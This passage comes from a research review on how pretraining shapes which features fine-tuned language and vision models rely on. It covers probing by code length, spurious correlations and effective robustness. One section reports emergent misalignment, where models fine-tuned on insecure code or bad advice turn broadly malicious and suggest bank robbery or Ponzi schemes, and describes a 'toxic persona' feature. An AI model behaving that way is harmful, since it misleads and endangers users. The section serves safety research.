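Anguita and colleagues tested these predictions on ResNet-18, a standard image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Smaller starting weights in the early layers, which correspond to a negative λ, improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning. Larger starting weights throughout the network reduced it. Some sizes ranked out of the expected order, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. With the better settings, the final layer's representation used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and nearly all of those came from pretraining, as expected in the intermediate regime.

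They also pretrained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as on a clock. Smaller starting weights in the first layer generally helped here too. Fine-tuning was noticeably harder when the new modulus shared no prime factors with those in pretraining, and so probably had fewer features in common with them.

The regime may differ between network designs. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) introduced an earlier version of the theory and found that shrinking a ResNet's weights after pretraining improved fine-tuning. The same treatment made vision transformers worse, apparently because they were already in the intermediate regime. They also found that, in simple nonlinear networks, a pretrained feature can help even if it is only similar to the one the new task needs, provided the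 two have comparable strength. Pretraining might therefore make meaning or word overlap easier to use without learning exactly the right feature.

None of these experiments compared a robust feature with a spurious one, and the test examples always came from the same source as the fine-tuning data. They support the idea that pretraining changes how much information a model needs to use each feature, but they can't show that the change favours robust features.

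### Masked-word prediction and single words

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why pretraining with masked language modelling should favour robust features. The theory covers spurious features that consist of single words. In hate speech detection, for example, words for minority groups often appear in hateful posts, so a model may flag a harmless post just because it contains the word "gay".

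Chiang divides each text into the spurious word and its context, and assumes three things:

1. It is possible to extract both parts from the text.
2. The word predicts the label with high accuracy, but not perfectly.
3. The context determines the label completely.

In pretraining, the network learns to estimate how likely each word is, given its context. Suppose half of all posts are hateful, and a certain word appears in 80% of the hateful posts and 20% of the others. A classifier that looks only for this word is right 80% of the time. The pretrained network can instead predict the word from the rest of the post. If the rest of the post affects the word's probability only by showing whether the post is hateful, a perfect network will give 0.8 for every hateful post and 0.2 for every other post. These predictions separate the two classes completely, even though the network has never seen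 a label.

Chiang proves that a perfect estimate of the word's probability always carries at least as much information about the label as the word itself. The word gives no further information about the label once we know that probability, because the label depends only on the context. A second theorem shows that some learning method can learn from the probability with no more examples, asymptotically, than learning from the word would take. The network therefore has a feature based on the context that is as easy to learn from as the word. Further theorems replace the third assumption with assumptions about what causes what.

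The third assumption fails for many words. In the sentence task, "not" may be a spurious clue that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but removing it also changes the meaning, so the context alone doesn't determine the label. The theory doesn't cover word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences, not a single word. Chiang also points out that people normally fine-tune the whole network on unmasked text instead of using its predicted probabilities, and that the network's prediction for another word could depend on the spurious one. The theorems show that there is an alternative that takes little information to learn, but not that fine-tuning will use it.

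To test this, Chiang pretrained networks on the training texts of a hate speech dataset, varying which words the pretraining could mask. Every hateful training example mentioned a minority group. The results are for test posts that mention such groups in inoffensive terms:

| Pretraining | Harmless posts flagged as hateful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 74.8% |
| Any word can be masked | 25.1% | 75.8% |
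| Group words are never masked | 32.5% | 73.7% |
| Equally many random words are left unmasked | 25.7% | 75.8% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because they mask the same number of words on average. Masking the group words reduced false alarms by about seven points and slightly improved accuracy, as the theory predicts. But pretraining reduced false alarms by about 14 points even without masking those words, so most of the benefit must come from something else. Accuracy also rose by only one point between the first row and the second. Unless very few of these posts were harmless, the pretrained network must have missed more of the hateful ones, so part of the drop in false alarms may have come from flagging fewer posts of any kind.

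A second test, on finding names in text, showed a similar pattern. Models were scored by F1, which falls when a model misses names or flags words that aren't names. On unfamiliar names, F1 was 38.7 without pretraining, 53.2 when pretraining never masked names, and 56.5 when it left random words unmasked instead.

### From penalties to bits

The penalties in the diagonal linear model resemble description lengths, and a standard method converts them to bits. If a code gives each weight a probability proportional to e^(−penalty), the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the penalty plus a constant, and dividing by ln 2 gives bits. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes the best-known case, ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. The ridge solution is the most probable set of weights if we assume beforehand that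 each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero. Applied to the earlier figures, the conversion suggests that pretraining saves (1.81 − 0.23)/0.693, or about 2.3 bits, on a feature with a weight of 1.

This figure ignores the constants, which differ between features because the probabilities for each feature's possible weights must add up to 1. For a pretrained feature, the penalty rises slowly as the weight grows, so the code spreads the probability over a wider range and has less for any particular weight. Including the constants reduces the saving to about 0.5 bits. Leaving a pretrained feature at zero then takes about 1.8 bits more than leaving an unused one there.

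The scale of the penalty is also arbitrary. Multiplying every penalty by ten would not change which solution has the smallest total, but it would turn 2.3 bits into 23. In *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) warn more generally against treating a penalty as a statement about probabilities. The same solution can also be the average under a quite different prior, and a penalty can lead to the right answer even when the true weights look nothing like the distribution it seems to assume. The model therefore gives the order of the penalties, but reading their sizes as bits is an interpretation.

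Marty and colleagues do estimate, in bits, how much information a network needs to learn each feature. They shuffle every feature except one, so that only that feature predicts the label, and train a network on the shuffled data. Their estimate is that network's prequential regret, the measure that Yang and colleagues used. Their networks started from random weights. Repeating the procedure with a pretrained network would give an estimate of how many bits pretraining saves on each feature, which is the comparison needed to test the reordering hypothesis.

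## Experiments on which features fine-tuned models use

After fine-tuning on a large collection of sentence pairs, the language model BERT tends to conclude from "the lawyer followed the judge" that "the judge followed the lawyer", because the second sentence uses only words from the first. Yet a classifier that reads BERT's internal representation can tell who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would rely on a weaker feature when it can represent a stronger one. They hypothesized that the model uses whichever feature is easier to extract, unless the fine-tuning data contain enough evidence against it. They measured ease of extraction in bits, so their study is the most direct test of whether fine-tuned models rely on the features that need the least information.

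### Probing by code length

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of text, such as each word's part of speech, from a frozen network's internal representations. Researchers usually reported the probe's accuracy, but Voita and Titov (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that accuracy can mislead. They probed ELMo, an early pretrained language model, on about 950,000 words with 45 possible tags. As a control, they also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it appeared. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising each word's tag.

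Voita and Titov then calculated the prequential code length of the tags given the representations, using blocks that roughly doubled in size.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| Next | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |

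The lowest layer appears to represent random tags better than real ones when judged by accuracy. Judged by code length, both layers represent real tags better, as expected. When Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them and code length in none.

A feature is highly extractable if its labels have a short code given the network's representation, which happens when a probe needs few labels to learn it well. Accuracy after training on many labels is a much less informative measure. In another experiment, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% when all the weights above the word layer were random, but the code was 192,000 bits long with the trained weights and 294,000 with the random ones. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) also responds to criticism of ordinary probing, and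 treats probes as a measure of inductive bias, a learner's preference among rules that fit the same data.

### Pairs of competing features

In each task that Lovering and colleagues built, a target feature always determines the label, and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. In one task, the model has to recognise grammatical sentences. The target feature is subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious one, so it is ungrammatical.

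Fine-tuning started with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, so either feature alone predicted every label. The experimenters then added sentences with only the spurious feature, at rates from 0.1% to 50%. These counterexamples are the evidence against that feature.

A two-part code predicts how much evidence a model should need. In a set of 2,000 sentences, correcting the spurious rule's errors takes about 21 bits if 0.1% of the sentences contradict it, 142 bits at 1% and 750 bits at 10%. If the target rule is 100 bits longer than the spurious one, it gives the shorter total at 1% but not at 0.1%. If it is 500 bits longer, the spurious rule still gives a slightly shorter total at 5%.

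Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by fine-tuning the whole network, which Voita and Titov had kept frozen. They counted the bits needed to send a feature's labels by fine-tuning the pretrained model, which is a conditional description length in the sense used earlier. For each of 20 pairs of features, they divided the spurious feature's code length by the target's, so a high ratio means the target is relatively easy to extract. They compared this ratio with the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, exceeded 0.99.

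| Model | Rank correlation between the ratio and the share needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |
| Network with pretrained word vectors only | −0.58 |

The easier the target feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to rely on it. When it was easier to extract than the spurious feature, they relied on it even without counterexamples. This case matters for the reordering hypothesis because the training labels did not favor either feature.

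The strength of the relationship depends on how one measures performance. In a web summary of the same study, Lovering and colleagues correlate the ratio with the average F-score across all the rates. With this measure, the correlation is 0.73 for GPT-2, close to BERT's 0.79, but drops to 0.14 for the network with only pretrained word vectors. That network could learn the target feature in isolation in only 11 of the 20 tasks, so it is a poor test of which feature a model tends to use.

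In a separate experiment, small networks without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2, which took about 360 bits to learn from 200,000 examples. When the target was the presence of a 1, which took about 290 bits, a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough to eliminate the errors. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the networks kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the training data contradicted it. The code for that target was about 398,000 bits, almost twice the length of the labels, because the classifiers overfitted to the early blocks. Such figures rank the features correctly but are poor estimates of how much information a good learner would need.

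Another problem with the correlations for language is that the two measures partly measure the same thing. Sentences that have a target feature without its spurious companion are hard to write, so Lovering and colleagues estimated the target's code length by training the model to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. A fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction from the counterexamples. In the number experiment, however, this way of estimating the code length agreed with a more direct one. Lovering and colleagues also say that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature more extractable, and checking whether the model then uses it more.

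### Representing a feature and preferring it

If extractability decides which feature a model uses, more pretraining should change the choice gradually. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning Which Features Matter*, using 12 RoBERTa models that they pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, and the public RoBERTa-Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

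The experiments paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and every negative sentence has neither property. Each test sentence has only one of these properties, and its structure differs from that of the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognising a template. In control tasks, only one feature predicts the label.

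Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on the control tasks, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled to learn two of the linguistic features, recognising adjectives and a particular verb construction. In the ambiguous tasks, all 12 of the new models mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-Base showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and even it often chose the surface feature. So models needed only a few million words of pretraining to represent most of the linguistic features, but somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words to prefer them.

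Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that contradicted the surface feature. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the linguistic feature. The last column of the next table is calculated from their thresholds, assuming a training set of 10,000 sentences and a network that behaves like an ideal two-part code. Such a network switches when the extra bits needed to describe the linguistic rule equal the bits needed to correct the surface rule's errors.

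| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed to switch | Implied extra length of the linguistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% | over 808 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 295 to 808 bits |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 114 to 295 bits |
| 30 billion | around zero | around zero |

This reading explains the delay. A model can reach almost perfect accuracy on a control task whether the feature takes 60 bits to learn or 900, because thousands of unambiguous labels are more than enough for either. Pretraining can therefore keep making a feature easier to extract long after accuracy has stopped improving. In an ambiguous task, the model switches to the linguistic feature only when that feature takes fewer bits to learn than its competitor.

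Warstadt and colleagues instead think that pretraining first teaches a model to represent features and then, much more slowly, which features matter. The two explanations would lead to different predictions only if a model's preference could change while the relative code lengths of the features stayed the same. Measuring both preference and code lengths on the same checkpoints would settle this, but the 2020 study measured only accuracy and preference. The models pretrained on less text were also smaller, so the amount of text may not account for the whole trend.

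Some of the preferences are hard to predict from intuition about how much information a feature takes to learn. Most of the models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, yet they strongly preferred to use title case. RoBERTa-Base usually relied on a grammatical property instead of the presence of "the", even when the presence of "the" predicted every training label. Pretraining may have made grammar so easy to extract that the grammatical rule took less information to learn than a rule as seemingly simple as spotting one common word, but without a measured code length this is only an explanation after the fact.

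### Learning from a few counterexamples

Real training data usually contain some counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that these counterexamples explain most of the advantage pretrained models have on two tests, HANS and PAWS. HANS contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. PAWS contains pairs of questions that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The models were trained on ordinary datasets, MNLI for the HANS test and QQP for the PAWS test.

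| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised accuracy on new data from the same source in every case, and it raised accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 points. On PAWS, it made little difference or slightly worsened the results.

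Among MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 contradict the overlap rule the way HANS does. Tu and colleagues removed pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, like the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not hurt performance. So pretraining helped these models learn the meaning rule from a small number of counterexamples, but did not make them use it over the overlap rule when there were hardly any. In terms of the reordering hypothesis, pretraining narrowed the gap between meaning and overlap but did not reverse their order.

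QQP has only 247 counterexamples of the kind that PAWS tests, and they are also harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and only approached 90%. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. Slow learning means a long prequential code, so the uneven gains fit the idea that a rule that takes more information to learn should need more counterexamples.

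Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-Base's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. The additional datasets mainly helped the model learn from the counterexamples it already had.

Longer fine-tuning also improved accuracy on HANS. An earlier group had reported 53.8% for BERT-Base, and Tu and colleagues reached 62.5% by training for longer. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A two-part code with fixed lengths can't explain this, because the labels and the pretrained model stayed the same. Comparing code lengths shows which rule is shorter overall, but gradient descent may take a long time to reach that rule.

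Extractability also has to be measured before fine-tuning to be a useful predictor. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed BERT models after fine-tuning on MNLI, some with methods designed to stop them relying on word overlap. They measured how many times shorter the code for whether two sentences overlap became when it used the model's representation. This compression was 1.9 for the pretrained model, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.9 after fine-tuning with one of the debiasing methods. Yet the debiased model correctly classified 74.0% of the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rule, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary one. A model may need to detect overlap to treat those pairs differently, so high extractability after fine-tuning is not evidence that the model relies on the feature in the wrong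 way.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

The results for supervised fine-tuning might not carry over to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) adapted the experiment to GPT-2. The model continued film reviews, and a second model scored how positive its text was. In one task, the prompt began with a rating, and the reward favoured positive text if the rating was above 6 out of 10 and negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

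When the training data had no counterexamples, the model earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. When the target was easiest to extract, the model did well on prompts with only the spurious feature, whatever the training data. In three tasks where the target was progressively harder to extract, the model did well on those prompts only once counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the data, respectively.

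Results were mixed on prompts with only the target feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. In most tasks, adding counterexamples did not teach the model to respond to the target alone. The model may have learned the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases, which would get a high reward without using the intended rule. In the hardest task, with many counterexamples, it seemed to stop using the target and write negative text for every prompt. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the correlations describe only runs that had partly succeeded.

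### When the cheap solution is unwanted

These experiments used models from 2018 and 2019, and the experimenters knew which two features were competing. With larger models, fine-tuning can bring out a general solution that nobody intended. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

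Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A GPT-4o model they had trained on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, and its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

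At least two rules fit the training data in such a case. The narrow rule is to give bad advice about cars, and the general rule is to give bad or malicious answers to everything. Suppose the general rule takes 100 bits to bring out of the pretrained model, and restricting it to cars takes another 30. Since every training example is about cars, the restriction never improves a prediction, so training favours the shorter general rule. Without pretraining, the narrow rule should be shorter, because the general rule would require the network to learn what malicious behaviour looks like in every other subject. The general rule can be the shorter one only if pretraining has already stored it as a unit. Emergent misalignment may therefore be a case in which pretraining shortens the wrong solution most.

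Soligo, Turner and colleagues similarly argue that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their evidence as measures of efficiency and stability. These measures don't count bits, but stability is linked to description length, because a solution that tolerates small disturbances needs less precise weights and can therefore have a shorter description. The change to the model can also be very small. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and Turner's group in which a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

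Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which might move training from one solution to another. They wanted a run that fitted the financial advice at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. The largest difference in behavior they found between such runs was small, and it shrank as they evaluated the models on more questions. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This fits the idea that ordinary training finds the general solution first, although changing the learning rate is a limited way to search for alternatives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same solution.

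Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. The grader's scores contain much less information than written examples, so the researchers conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal activity as it processed pretraining data. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into many separate features. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, which they call the toxic persona feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

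In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the general solution was in the model before fine-tuning, and suggests which part of the pretraining data it came from.

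### Rival explanations of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning may instead undo the model's safety training, so that it behaves more like the pretrained model again. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. On their two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness of a misaligned model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.30 with that of the pretrained model's answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions also caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones.

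But forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. If the misalignment came from forgetting that any fine-tuning causes, the controls should have become more misaligned too.

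Other researchers attribute the effect to the intention implied by the training data. An assistant that secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, and a model that has learned to predict people's behaviour from text could infer that. This is similar to the explanation based on how much information a behaviour takes to learn, because the inference is useful only if the model already knows how malicious people behave. Domingues and colleagues also list explanations based on the training process. They argue that nobody can yet decide between the explanations, since each rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods.

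Measurement adds to the uncertainty. Most studies ask a language model to judge answers to a few to about fifty questions, and the measured rates of misalignment change with the questions, the judge and the threshold. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, which would suggest that reversing it also takes little information. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that apparently rapid realignment in its own experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses. When the lengths were equal, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The number of examples needed to reverse a behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how much information the reversal takes.

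A single general solution may also be too simple an explanation. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items to score eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could score very differently across the eight kinds. If one rule that takes little information to learn explained everything, we would expect the scores to be more alike. Pretraining may have stored several such rules, with the fine-tuning data determining which one takes the least information to learn.

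*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) changed models before fine-tuning them, as Lovering and colleagues had suggested doing to change how extractable a feature is. It first trained the models on ordinary web data, which made their responses under a particular opening instruction more like their default responses. This reduced the distance between the corresponding internal representations. It then fine-tuned the models under that instruction and found that the new behaviour spread more widely to other instructions than it did without the earlier training. How broadly a model generalises from narrow data therefore depends on how its earlier training has organised its representations, and developers can change this before fine-tuning.

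## Which changes in the data pretraining protects against

Pretrained models usually do better on changed data than models trained from scratch, but they also do better on data like the fine-tuning data. To find out whether pretraining makes a model more robust or only more accurate in general, researchers compare the model's out-of-distribution accuracy with the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution accuracy.

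### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced this comparison in a study of 204 ImageNet classifiers. One of their tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. Every model did worse on the new photographs. But among 78 standard models, accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. If β(x) is the out-of-distribution accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy x, a model's effective robustness is

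ρ = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy).

The trend is close to a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). Suppose that for models trained from scratch, the out-of-distribution position is always 0.5 below the in-distribution position.

| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
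|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 80% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0 |
| Pretrained, A | 90% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0 |
| Pretrained, B | 90% | 84.0% | 78.3% | 5.7 points |

Model A gains almost 15 points on the changed data, and its drop in accuracy shrinks from 16.6 points to 11.7. But it has no effective robustness, because a model trained from scratch to 90% accuracy would do just as well on the changed data. A smaller drop therefore does not by itself show that pretraining increases effective robustness.

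*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar trends for many other changes. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a reproduction of the dataset. But some changes produce no such line. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. Effective robustness is therefore meaningful only where the models used for comparison follow a clear trend.

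Pretraining does not always make a model more accurate on changed data than its accuracy on the original data would predict. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 reproduction and on satellite images from later years, these networks followed the same trend between original and changed data as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, they followed a different trend. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows animals and objects from more viewpoints than the cameras in the fine-tuning data did.

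### Smaller drops on language tasks

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 models on seven language datasets, changing the source or subject of the text between training and testing. For example, a model might train on reviews of American restaurants and then classify reviews of Japanese ones.

Pretrained transformers often lost much less accuracy than older models when the test data differed from the training data. On a test of how similar two sentences are in meaning, the score of an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word) fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT-Base, trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 81.4% on new telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

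Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, a related model, did not have smaller drops. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT-Large, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. The quantity of data alone can't explain the advantage of transformers, because BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens, while the GloVe word vectors in some of the older models were trained on about 840 billion. Since the older models often started from pretrained word vectors, the comparison was not simply between pretrained and unpretrained models.

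Hendrycks and colleagues measured drops in performance rather than effective robustness. Their results on film reviews come closer to showing effective robustness, because models with similar in-distribution accuracy differed out of distribution, and the pretrained transformers did best. However, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) later studied more than 350 question-answering models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* and found that in many cases in-distribution performance alone determined out-of-distribution performance.

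In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) tested a different kind of robustness by flipping between 30% and 90% of the training labels in two film-review datasets and leaving the test labels alone. They scored models by how little their accuracy changed, and transformers did worse than LSTMs by this measure.

| Model | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | Change |
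|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 94.9% | 88.7% | −6.2 points |
| BERT-Base | 91.4% | 80.4% | −11.0 points |
| Best LSTM | 86.3% | 82.9% | −3.3 points |
| Summed word vectors | 80.8% | 80.5% | −0.2 points |

The last model got the best robustness score, although it was the least accurate with correct labels. RoBERTa was still the most accurate with 30% of the labels wrong. The paper's averages by type of model also exaggerate the fall for transformers, because the figure for 30% wrong labels comes from BERT-Base alone. The study does show that pretraining doesn't stop a model from learning from bad labels, but it provides little evidence about how models handle changed inputs.

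A more direct criticism is that the changes in earlier language tests were too mild. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that SST and IMDb, two film-review datasets that researchers often pair, are among the most similar in meaning of the sentiment datasets they compared. They built a harder benchmark, BOSS, with 20 datasets across five tasks. T5-Large, a pretrained model fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews, scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb. It scored only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which contains sentences written to fool models. Random guessing among the three classes would score about 33%.

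Yuan and colleagues chose BOSS's datasets partly because accuracy fell on them, so these drops are not typical. BOSS also doesn't compare pretrained models with models trained from scratch, so it can't show how much pretraining helps. It does show that better in-distribution accuracy can come with worse out-of-distribution accuracy. As models improved on MNLI, the standard set of sentence pairs, their accuracy on the harder ANLI first fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models first learned shortcuts such as word overlap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who built a similar benchmark called *GLUE-X*, also describe out-of-distribution generalisation as a continuing problem for pretrained models.

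### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Pretraining helps with some changes in the data and not others. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) first examined 55 pretrained image models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on sketches of the same objects, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest model had a billion weights and had trained on 2 billion captioned images.

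They distinguish two ways a model can fail. One is poor extrapolation, as when a model fine-tuned only on daytime photographs has to classify ones taken at night. The other is dataset bias, in which the fine-tuning data contain the same kinds of input as the new data but in proportions that make a shortcut useful. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may use the setting to tell them apart and do badly when the proportions reverse. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias.

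The reasoning comes from a linear classifier, which chooses a label according to the sign of a weighted total of the input features. For inputs x with labels y of +1 or −1, fine-tuning minimises the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the training examples. The analysis has three steps:

1. The gradient of this loss is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Gradient descent can therefore move the weights only in directions that combine those inputs.
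2. Any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs never changes. It has no effect on the training predictions either.
3. Within the directions that training can reach, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, w\*. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent reaches that point from any start.

The final weights are therefore

w = w\* + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the training inputs.

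The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

In the earlier example of cows and camels, let the animal feature be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background feature +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Every training photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and 12% of the labels are wrong. Because the two features always agree, the data determine only the sum of their weights, which is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Training changes both weights by the same amount, so it preserves the difference between them.

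| Starting weights (animal, background) | Final weights | Total for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 (undecided) |
| 3, 1 | 2, 0 | +2 (cow) |
| 1, 3 | 0, 2 | −2 (camel) |

If the training data also include some cows on sand and camels on grass, again with a few wrong labels, the two features no longer always agree. The data then determine the weights in every direction, so training ends at the same weights from all three starting points. If the background still helps predict the labels, for instance because the animal is partly hidden in some photographs, the trained model will use the background however good the pretraining was.

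Spurious features can therefore involve either extrapolation or dataset bias. If a shortcut fits every training example, the model has to extrapolate, because the training set lacks the photographs that would expose the shortcut. Pretraining can then determine whether the model uses it. This matches the experiments by Lovering and colleagues, in which models used the more extractable of two equally predictive features. A shortcut that fits most but not all of the training examples is a case of dataset bias.

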